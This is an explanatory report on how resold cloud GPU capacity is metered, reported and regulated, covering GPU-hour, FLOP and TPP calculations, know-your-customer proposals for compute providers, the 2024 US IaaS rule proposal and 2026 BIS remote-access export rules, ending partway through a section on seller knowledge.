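# Reporting Compute Usage and Protecting Customers When Cloud GPU Capacity Is Resold

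## How GPU capacity is resold and how usage is counted

Companies train and run most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs). Data-center GPUs are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so many companies rent them. They usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a supplier provides processing, storage or networking and the customer runs whatever software it likes. Often the supplier is reselling capacity it bought from another company and does not operate the machines itself. The companies then have to settle who measures each customer's usage, who discloses the measurements and to whom, and who is responsible to the customer when the machines stop working.

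The following example is invented, and the later questions will use it too. A host, the company that operates the data center and its GPUs, rents 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs (an older data-center chip still on the rental market) to a reseller for 30 days. That is 512 × 720 hours, or 368,640 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU that a customer holds for one hour, whether or not the customer keeps it busy. The reseller has three end customers, the companies that run their own work on the machines. One takes 256 GPUs for the whole month, and the other two share the rest. At the end of the month, the host sends the reseller one invoice, and the reseller invoices each of its three customers.

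If 64 of the largest customer's GPUs fail for two days, the customer loses 3,072 GPU-hours and will not want to pay for them. The host has the fault logs, but the customer's contract is with the reseller, which must get those logs or take the customer's word before it corrects the bill. A government might also ask whether anyone used the 512 GPUs to train a model above a certain size. The host can tell which machines were running and roughly how hard, but may not know which customers were using them.

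### Forms of resale

In the trade, "reseller" often means a company that buys capacity wholesale from a hyperscaler (one of the largest clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure) and sells it under its own brand. According to Higashi, in *Direct, marketplace or reseller*, a guide for a directory of about a thousand GPU clouds, the GPU, network and storage all stay with the hyperscaler, while the reseller adds a portal, its own prices and often software for managing AI jobs. A customer may not notice the difference. The directory's classifications are based on checks such as whose network a provider's internet addresses belong to, rather than on providers' descriptions of themselves, and a provider's type is left "pending" when the evidence is too weak. From here on, "reseller" is used more broadly to mean any company that obtains GPU capacity from a host or another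 reseller and sells it under its own contract.

A managed service provider, a firm that runs other companies' IT for a fee, usually resells accounts at a large cloud provider. It administers each account, pays the cloud provider and bills the customer whose work runs there. The cloud provider meters these accounts like any others, so each customer has a separate usage record unless the managed service provider has put several customers into one account.

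Marketplaces match buyers with suppliers, and their legal positions vary. In the kind that Higashi describes, the customer contracts with the marketplace, but an independent operator supplies the machines, and that operator can change from one booking to the next. NVIDIA's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads* describes Nvidia's own marketplace, where a buyer submits a request, cloud companies that Nvidia has certified accept or reject it, and the two sides then finalize terms. In that arrangement, Nvidia looks more like a broker than a seller. A customer who wants a refund needs to know which kind of marketplace it used.

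Wholesale reverses the first arrangement. A smaller host sells its capacity to a hyperscaler or another cloud, which resells it to its own customers. vCluster's *Selling GPU Capacity Wholesale Buys You Time. Are You Using It?* (2026) warns hosts that the people using the machines are the hyperscaler's customers, and that the host learns neither their names nor the purpose of their work. vCluster sells software to hosts that want customers of their own, so it has a reason to portray wholesale as a poor long-term choice, but its point about who knows the customer follows from the structure of the deal.

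These forms can also be combined. A hyperscaler can rent GPUs from a smaller host and sell them to a reseller, which puts two companies between the host and the person using the GPUs. Higashi notes that some operators with their own GPUs resell hyperscaler capacity as overflow, so one supplier can be a host for some of a customer's GPUs and a reseller for others.

### Duties and audiences

Measuring usage, disclosing it and answering for failures are separate duties that different companies can hold. Measuring means recording which GPUs each customer held and for how long, and perhaps how heavily the GPUs were used. Disclosing means handing over a usage report, a record of how much capacity someone supplied, when and to whom. Answering for a failure means owing the customer a refund, a credit or replacement capacity. In the chain above, the host is well placed to measure usage, but it has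 no contract with the three end customers and owes them no report or refund unless a contract or a law requires it. The reseller owes the customers both a report and a refund, and depends on the host for much of the evidence.

Usage reports also have two audiences with different needs. A paying customer checking a bill needs the GPU model, start and stop times, interruptions and price for each billing period, but not the names of others using the host's machines. A government looking for large AI training runs or for users under export restrictions does need those names. It also wants a measure of computing work, since old and new chips do very different amounts of computing in an hour. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that cloud providers report twice a year the total computing work of each customer above some threshold, supported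 by billing and utilization records. The reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, or to accredited auditors.

The customer worries that the supplier counted too many hours, while the government worries that somebody counted too little work, so a record that satisfies one may be no use to the other.

### What each party can see

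*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and on interviews to list what a cloud provider can normally observe. Providers have customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. They also have billing data, such as the hardware a customer requested and the hours they held it, which the customer would find hard to falsify. They monitor power draw and network traffic between machines to keep the cluster healthy. Some also collect readings from inside each machine, such as how busy the GPU's cores and memory are. By design, providers do not normally inspect customers' code and data.

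Heim and colleagues consider a single provider that holds all of these records. When capacity is resold, the records are split. The host has the machine allocations, power readings and network traffic, while the reseller knows who its tenants are and which GPUs it assigned to each. Whoever controls a machine's low-level software gets the readings from inside it. A host that rents out bare machines may have handed that control to the reseller or the end customer, in which case it has to rely on measurements taken from outside the machine.

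Power draw is the obvious way for a host to estimate usage from outside, but the estimate is rough. NVIDIA gives the H100 a maximum draw of 700 watts, so the 256 GPUs in the customer's cluster can draw up to about 179 kilowatts, not counting other equipment. A host can easily tell an idle month from a busy one. It cannot calculate the amount of computing directly from power use because, as Heim and colleagues point out, power does not rise in proportion to the work done, and both arithmetic and moving data use energy.

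The end customer can count its compute usage without hardware records because it sees its own jobs. For many large language models, the number of operations in training is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) × the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). One example in the European Union's guidance is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The host and the reseller would normally know neither the parameter count nor the token count.

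### Units

Customers pay by the GPU-hour, which measures how long they held the chips. Utilization is the share of a GPU's peak speed that a workload achieves over a period, but the utilization percentage in common monitoring tools is usually the share of time in which the GPU was doing anything at all. A GPU can be busy for a whole hour by that measure and still reach only a third of its peak speed, because it spends much of the hour waiting for data from memory or other GPUs.

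FLOP (floating-point operations) is a count of the additions and multiplications a chip has carried out, and FLOP per second is the speed at which it does them. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish the two because total FLOP suits a limit on the size of a training run, while FLOP per second suits a cap on the capacity a customer may hold at any one time.

The peak speed in Nvidia's specification table for the H100 is twice the peak for ordinary work. The table lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a common number format for AI training. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero in models that suit it. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for the university's own computing cluster, the values are half as large without sparsity. The peak for ordinary work is therefore 989.5 trillion operations per second.

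Export controls use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's peak performance regardless of how much the chip is used. In the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines TPP as twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The factor of two is there because datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. BIS also excludes sparsity, so the H100, which performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second without it, has a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. That is well below 21,000, one of the thresholds that BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets for exports to China.

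The TPP formula includes bit length to adjust for number format. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP score is 15,832 at both. FLOP counts have no such adjustment, because the European Commission (2025) tells AI developers to count all operations equally, whatever the format. A customer that trains at 8 bits can therefore perform twice as many countable operations as one that trains at 16 bits in the same GPU-hours.

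### One customer's month

The usual formula for computing work is:

FLOP = peak speed × utilization × seconds × number of GPUs

Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud providers use it, and the European Commission offers the same product to AI developers as one of two methods. Take the customer with 256 H100s. It held them for 30 days, which is 184,320 GPU-hours on the invoice and 2,592,000 seconds for each GPU. At 16 bits, the formula gives these results:

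| Utilization | FLOP over the month |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| 60% | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 30% | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 15% | 9.8 × 10²² |

The invoice is the same in every row. Billed hours set an upper limit on the work the customer did but do not measure it. The limit can be calculated from billing data alone and can rule out a training run that would have exceeded it. Because it covers everything the customer ran that month, the total is also an upper bound for any single job, as Heim and colleagues observe. The 256 GPUs may have trained one model or forty.

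Real workloads fall well short of the top row. Heim and colleagues assume 34% of peak speed in an example of a very large training run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a Commission case in which a model used 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, almost exactly the total for the 512-GPU chain, and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The maximum for that many hours at 16-bit precision is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the GPUs averaged roughly half their peak speed.

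The gap matters because some legal tests use FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which developers fall under the EU's AI Act. They classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate, for example, language or images. If the customer in the chain spent its whole month training one such model, it crossed that threshold at 30% utilization and fell just short at 15%, but the bill doesn't show which happened.

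When a provider cannot measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it apply a default figure to the billed hours or infer the work from power draw. With a default, the reported total depends heavily on the figure chosen. A reseller that assumes 45%, halfway between 30% and 60%, would report 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and the true total would differ by a third of that if utilization were at either end of the range. The Commission allows developers a margin of 30% on their own estimates of training compute, so even a sensible midpoint can fall outside it. A developer that logs its own jobs can make a better estimate, but a host or reseller with only billing records cannot.

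## The case for making the cloud provider answer for its resellers

In the 512-GPU resale chain, the host has the machine records and the reseller has the customers' names. A government that wants both could make the host responsible for its reseller. The host would have to pass on the reports that officials want, make the reseller check its customers, and stop supplying a reseller that refuses. The same duty could fall on a hyperscaler that rents its machines from a smaller host, so "provider" here means whichever company supplies the reseller.

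The argument is mostly practical, since regulators would have fewer companies to supervise. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule on cloud customers, estimates that it would affect about 25 companies without resellers and up to 1,837 with them. Both figures are rough. The higher one includes all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably sell no cloud infrastructure. The lower one is far below the roughly one thousand GPU clouds in Higashi's directory, but many of those are resellers, and Heim and colleagues point out that only a limited number of companies can supply enough computing for the largest models.

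Providers also have useful records already, because they bill by chip and by hour, and they can stop supplying. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, contrast this with export controls on chips, since nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country. A provider can reduce or end a customer's access at any time, even on bare machines where the customer runs all the software, because the provider still controls the network.

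### Checking the largest customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it will use the service for. Banks run these checks to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim want US cloud providers to run them on customers that buy enough computing to train the most capable models. When they wrote, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent one in the cloud. The chip rules of 2026 address this gap through the hardware.

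Egan and Heim would set the scheme's threshold at about the amount of computing that went into the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. A provider converts each customer's billed chip-hours into a number of operations and keeps a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects its registration documents and the names of its directors, senior managers and owners, and checks them against government registries. It also asks in general terms what the computing is for. It then reports any customer that fits a high-risk profile, such as a company with unclear funding or one on the Entity List (foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply with controlled goods). A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.

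Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than the threshold and the few large developers use far more. An order of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, and the buyer usually negotiates it with the provider's sales staff, who want to know who is paying.

Resale makes the provider's running total misleading because it combines the usage of all the reseller's customers. A reseller with hundreds of small customers could cross the threshold even if none of them is training a large model, and a developer that rents from several resellers could cross it while each reseller stays below. Egan and Heim say little about this. Their list of checks includes looking into companies that sublease the computing "where relevant", and a footnote suggests that officials could search for undisclosed resale. To apply the threshold properly, the provider would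 need each reseller to break down its total by customer.

A high threshold also leaves out most resold capacity. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order on AI, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 512 GPUs in the example can perform at most 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a month, so the three customers together would need more than six years at full speed to reach it. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of that size needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Calculating from the H100's 16-bit peak speed, with the same utilization and time, gives about 38,000, and newer chips would reduce the number further. A provider would notice a customer of that size anyway.

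Developers might respond by splitting a training run among several providers, much as US bank customers broke up transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim would let providers share information to catch this, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. One technique they suggest is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

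Banking also shows that a duty on intermediaries needs enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

### Four roles for providers

In 2024 Heim, Egan and colleagues extended the idea from identity checks to four roles for providers. As securers, providers protect the models, data and equipment in their data centers from theft and attack. As record keepers, they store information on how much computing each customer used, and in many cases would release it only when a law or warrant required it. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity, whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing it took. As enforcers, they refuse, slow down or cut off customers that break the rules.

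A host that sells through a reseller can still protect the building and disconnect machines. It can do only part of the verifier's job, because it needs the reseller to identify which customer is running each workload.

Heim and colleagues think that providers could recognize very large training runs. In such runs, thousands of GPUs on a fast network work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one line of research, software trained on monitoring data from AI chips distinguished workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few hardware setups, so workloads would be harder to distinguish in a commercial cloud. Even at 95% accuracy, the software would misclassify 50 of every 1,000 jobs, and some of those mistakes could lead a provider to report an innocent customer.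 A customer could also disguise its training run, though this would waste expensive GPU time.

Because providers do not normally see a customer's code or data, they cannot confirm which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might eventually help by running a check inside a protected area of a chip, such as the one in the H100, and releasing only the result. This would suit resale because a customer could send the result straight to a regulator without showing its code to the reseller or the host. However, Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated confidential computing for oversight in commercial use.

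The 2024 paper also revises the 2023 scheme. Providers would record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer that moves from one provider to the next could keep its total at each provider low but would still need a lot of computing at once. The checks would cover American as well as foreign developers of the largest models. Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 proposal adds a reporting schedule, with totals due twice a year.

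Someone would also have to check the providers. Heim and colleagues note that some providers develop AI themselves or have close financial ties to developers, and so have a motive to help with false reports. The researchers suggest spot checks, whistleblower protections and possibly licenses for providers. A host has a similar conflict of interest when a reseller fills a large part of its data center.

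### The US proposal of January 2024

The US proposal implements executive orders from two presidents. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US IaaS. It responded to foreign hackers who rented US servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. Foreign resellers made these hackers harder to trace because they might not record their customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, added requirements for foreign resellers and for reporting AI training. Commerce published a proposal covering both orders on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April.

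On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reseller duties and the training reports. The revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984. The 2024 text is a proposal and would bind providers only if it became a final rule.

The Department of Commerce would apply the rule to any US person that offers IaaS, including US resellers. If the reseller in the example is a US company, it would need a customer identification program, which is a written procedure for collecting and verifying identities, but it could adopt the host's program by agreement. The host would not have to certify the reseller's program or collect a copy. The definition of a provider excludes foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

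Under its program, a provider collects a customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it manages the account. The provider must establish whether the customer or any of its beneficial owners is foreign. A beneficial owner is a person who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The provider then verifies the identity of any who are foreign, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they are. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used.

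The host becomes answerable when the reseller is foreign. It may supply a foreign reseller only if that reseller has a written program that meets the same standard for identity checks, records and periodic review. The proposal sets these deadlines:

| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce asks for a foreign reseller's program | Provider hands over a copy | 10 calendar days |
| Routine certification | Provider certifies its own program and each foreign reseller's | Every year |
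| Foreign reseller learns of a covered AI training run | Reseller reports it to the provider | 15 calendar days |
| Provider receives the reseller's report | Provider files it with Commerce | 30 calendar days from the transaction |
| Provider knows that a foreign reseller has not fixed a failing program | Provider ends the relationship | 30 calendar days |

The yearly forms list all of a provider's foreign resellers and state how many foreign customers' accounts remain unverified. They also describe the tools for detecting large training runs. Before taking on a new foreign reseller, the provider would have to notify Commerce of the reseller's program.

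The reports on AI training cover foreign customers whose work could produce a large model with the potential to assist cyberattacks. Commerce planned to set the technical criteria in later notices. The duty to report depends on the provider's or reseller's "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is very probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A report includes the names of the customer and its owners, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the main type of chip. It also describes the customer's security practices and any theft of model files in the previous four years. The host in the example could fill in the type of chip itself, but it would need to get the customer's name from the reseller, and the reseller would probably need to get the number of operations from the customer.

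The regulation would give a reseller some chance to repair its program before the provider has to end the relationship within 30 days. If the provider receives evidence that the reseller has failed to maintain a program, it must take steps to close the account. The 30-day deadline applies only if the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of malicious use. The preamble describes a stricter rule, under which the provider must end the relationship within 30 days of receiving the evidence. Failure to report AI training has a separate procedure, in which the provider asks for proof of compliance and suspends supply if the failure continues.

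The penalties would give providers reason to comply. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity program if it had good measures against abuse, including oversight of its resellers, but it would still have to report AI training.

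The proposal is unclear about chains with more than one reseller. Suppose a US host supplies a foreign reseller, which supplies a second foreign reseller. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as a company with an account at a US provider, which excludes the second one. Under that description, the first reseller would have to identify the second, but nobody would have to identify the second reseller's customers. The regulation's own definition does not mention an account at a US provider, so it might include the second reseller. If it does, the US host would have to answer for a company it has no contract with.

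### Effectiveness and lost business

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, urged Commerce to drop both the identity checks and the AI reports. ITIF's main objection, in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, is that the people the government most wants to find will lie. They can use stolen payment cards, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that have already passed verification. ITIF's examples include Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

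This objection is strong for ordinary cyberattacks, because an attacker may need only a few cheap servers for a short time and can go elsewhere if one provider refuses. It is weaker for very large AI training runs, because nobody is likely to rent tens of thousands of GPUs with a stolen card, and a provider with a handful of such customers can investigate each one thoroughly. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers follow the example of banks, which may commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients. They do not defend the broader plan to check all foreign customers, and they cite criticism of it from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a presidential advisory body whose work ITIF also cites. Egan and Heim acknowledge that shell companies remain a problem at any scale.

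ITIF also argues that providers cannot tell foreign customers from American ones without asking everyone for proof of identity, since a foreign customer could claim to be American. Heim and colleagues would check the largest American developers too, which removes the problem above a threshold, but the objection still applies below it. The proposed rule would have providers collect basic information from all prospective customers to find out which are foreign.

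ITIF also objects to the comparison with banks, because a bank sees the content of a transaction while a cloud provider generally does not see what its customers are doing. That limits any report on a customer's purpose, but matters less for a report on the amount of computing, which providers can estimate from billing records. ITIF also argues that a computing threshold is arbitrary and that malicious users can stay just below it. Staying below the threshold is the structuring problem again, and resale makes it worse because a user can spread work over several resellers.

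ITIF expects US providers to lose law-abiding foreign customers, who would go elsewhere rather than have their details reported to the US government. European governments already distrust US clouds because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps US authorities obtain data that American companies store abroad. Identity checks would also be slow, since staff would have to examine documents from many countries in many languages.

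The official cost estimate is too incomplete to settle this. The Department of Commerce put the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, but it counted only compliance work, such as writing programs and instructing foreign resellers, and left out lost sales. It also lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits, and it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the providers have that information.

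Egan and Heim accept that the United States could drive customers away if it acted alone. They recommend negotiating common standards with other countries, as governments have done against money laundering, and keeping the threshold high enough to affect few customers. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, and that government would share some of the information with Washington. This might reassure a European customer, but it depends on agreements between governments.

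If the United States checks direct customers, it has good reason to include foreign resellers, because a customer could otherwise avoid the checks by renting the same machines through a company abroad. The duty on resellers protects whatever value those checks have, but it cannot make ineffective checks work. As a fallback, ITIF sensibly asked that Commerce, if it went ahead, set criteria and a date for reviewing whether the checks caught or deterred anyone.

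### Customers without a contract

Suppose the reseller in the example is foreign and the host has to answer for it. The host knows from its own equipment that it supplied 368,640 GPU-hours. From network traffic, it can probably see that 256 of the GPUs worked as one group for the whole month and so did at most 6.6 × 10²³ operations at 16-bit precision. It may also see which internet addresses connected to those GPUs. None of this proves that the user was the company in the reseller's records.

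The host could also pick a few machines and a date, and have the reseller provide the customer's name, the documents the reseller relied on and the results of its checks. It could ask for each customer's GPU-hours and see whether they add up to 368,640. If the reseller left a customer off the list, the total would fall short, unless the reseller had added that customer's hours to another's. The total would not reveal a false name, or a customer that had sublet its GPUs to another company.

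A reseller has good reason to resist such requests. The host could use its customer list to sell to those customers directly. Customers may not want a company they have never dealt with to hold their owners' identity documents, and privacy law may restrict the transfer. The 2024 proposal avoids part of this conflict because the yearly forms contain descriptions and numbers, and the host receives customers' names only in reports of AI training. But the host would have to certify a reseller's program largely from paperwork, with penalties for false statements.

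The host also has less precise control over access in a resale chain. Ending the reseller's contract would stop all three customers' work, and those who had done nothing wrong would have losses to recover. Disconnecting only the 256 GPUs would be fairer, but the host needs to know which customer was using them. A flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a reseller to pass a duty on to its own customers, could help. The host could require the reseller to reserve the right to inspect customers' records and disconnect a customer that refuses. If the reseller did not use that right, the host could act only against the reseller, because the customer has no contract with the host.

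## The case for making responsibility follow the chips

The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would apply only to US persons, so it would not cover a Malaysian company that runs its own data center and rents out American GPUs. Export controls can reach that company, because US law continues to cover controlled chips after they leave the country. Some US officials and lawmakers therefore want responsibility to follow the hardware, so that any company that sells, holds or runs controlled chips should know who ultimately uses them, even when several contracts separate the company from that user.

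The argument starts from the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, and companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called such gaps "dangerous export control loopholes" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

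The hardware also gives officials some leverage. A foreign host that might ignore a questionnaire from Washington is more likely to answer one from the company that will supply its next GPUs.

BIS adopted this approach in two rules in 2026. The January rule covers chips going to China, and the November rule covers chips in data centers elsewhere that serve Chinese customers.

### The January rule

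The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) loosened the controls. BIS used to presume it would refuse a license to send advanced chips to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Several of these conditions cover people who would use the chips remotely.

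The exporter must get a description of the KYC procedures of the ultimate consignee, the final recipient of the chips, and send it to BIS. These procedures must keep out military users, weapons programs and companies that BIS has blacklisted. The exporter must also list the intended remote IaaS users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. A cloud company in Shanghai that buys H200s would therefore have to disclose most of its customers.

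If the consignee rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the consignee nor its customers give a prohibited party remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on them. The exporter must also verify that neither passes on the weights (learned values) of a model trained on the chips to a user that the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter can get the list of remote users from the consignee or any other party to the transaction that knows who they are, which in a resale chain might be the reseller. The rule does not require the reseller to cooperate, but an exporter that cannot complete the certification again faces the presumption of refusal.

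A list of intended users can go out of date quickly because a cloud company constantly gains and loses customers, and the rule sets no schedule for updating the list. The rule is much stricter about the chips themselves. An independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country. BIS says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications, including those about remote users, but a Chinese cloud company's customer list will be much harder to check than a chip's speed.

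The looser policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data center in Thailand still faces a presumption of denial. The obvious alternative was to rent from a Thai host, which BIS addressed ten months later.

### The November rule and its threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it has been binding since it took effect on 19 November 2026, although the agency is accepting comments until mid-January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced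 AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The main addition is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A seller needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for covered companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips in a group. Covered companies here are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran.

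The rule also counts access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a Chinese developer rents from a Singaporean reseller that rents from a Japanese host, the rule treats the developer as using the host's chips.

The National Law Review article on chip imports also estimates how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

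| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 GPUs | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Egan and Heim's scheme is designed to identify developers of the largest models, so it would not cover a customer of this size.

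The low threshold is easier to defend because only the computing used by covered companies counts toward it. A German company can rent ten times the threshold without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, although it may have to answer questions about its owners.

TPP is also easier to calculate than FLOP, because a host does not need to know how hard a customer used the chips. But TPP does not reflect how long the chips are rented. A covered company that rents 758 H100s for a week is over the threshold, while one that rents 512 for two months is under it, even though the second company does almost six times as much computing at the same utilization.

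### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally ends an earlier attempt to control AI chips worldwide, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, and BIS announced in May that it would not enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with treatment varying by country tier, though a buyer with small needs could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

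Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists what disappears with it: the exception for small buyers, a program for approving data center operators in advance, and a control on the weights of the most advanced models.

The old rule was based mostly on the number of chips delivered to a buyer, while section 744.24 is based on the computing power that covered companies can use. Under the new section, a Japanese host could buy 10,000 H100s without a license if it rented none of them to covered companies, but its supplier would need a license for 800 H100s if the host planned to rent them all to a Chinese developer.

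The November rule still controls some chips by destination. Sellers need a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them to prohibited users. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if someone files monthly reports with BIS. Law firms disagree about who must file. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must. WilmerHale says the supplier must, as does Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which specifies the "exporter, reexporter, or transferor". The second reading looks more likely, since the supplier relies on the exemption. WilmerHale describes the reports as containing detailed product information, so they would help BIS follow the chips but might reveal little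 about who rents them.

### Counting across resellers

Suppose the 512-GPU chain is in a data center in Japan. The reseller's H100s have a combined score of 512 × 15,832, or about 8.1 million TPP. Even if all three of its customers were covered companies, their combined total would be below the threshold. A second reseller of the same size in the same building, also serving only covered companies, would bring the total to about 16.2 million, but neither reseller could work that out from its own records.

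Most resellers will have a mix of customers. If the only covered company involved is the customer with 256 GPUs, that customer has access to about 4.1 million TPP, and the rest of the reseller's capacity doesn't count. But a reseller with a Chinese parent is itself a covered company, so all 512 of its GPUs would probably count even if every customer were Japanese.

It is less clear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the capacity of all covered companies or applies the threshold to each one separately. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies within the IFR's scope" receive, which sounds like one total. Katten describes a threshold for computing supplied to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", which sounds like a separate count for each. BIS's summary of the rule uses the plural, expressing concern about data centers that supply significant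 computing "to companies" from the listed countries. This fits a single total better, but BIS may not have had the question in mind when drafting the summary.

The choice matters a good deal when several resellers share a building:

| Covered companies in one data center | TPP they can use | Over the threshold if BIS adds them up? | Over it if BIS counts each company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 512 H100s from one reseller | 8.1 million | No | No |
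| Three with 256 each, from three resellers | 12.2 million | Yes | No |
| Two with 512 each, from two resellers | 16.2 million | Yes | No |
| One with 1,024, half from each of two resellers | 16.2 million | Yes | Yes |

If BIS uses one total, the host has to do the counting, because only the host deals with all the resellers. Each reseller could report how many GPUs its covered customers hold without naming them. Counting by company would require more disclosure. In the last row of the table, the host would need to recognize that the same company was renting from both resellers, perhaps through two subsidiaries with different names. A host that is unsure can use the total, because if the total is below 12 million, no single company can be above that number.

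The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centers, which are separate sites that share computing resources and workloads "as a unified whole". According to Katten, a digital link is enough, such as software that balances work between sites or copies data from one to the other. If a reseller rented from two hosts and used its own software to spread customers' jobs over both sites, the sites might be linked without either host knowing, and neither could count the other's GPUs.

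Customers can still stay under the threshold by splitting their GPUs across unlinked sites. A covered company with 700 H100s at each of two such sites would have 11.1 million TPP at each. It could not easily train one model on all 1,400 GPUs without linking the sites, but it could run copies of a trained model at both.

### What a seller has to ask

A seller needs a license under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use. Much of the rule therefore covers what a seller must do to show that it did not know.

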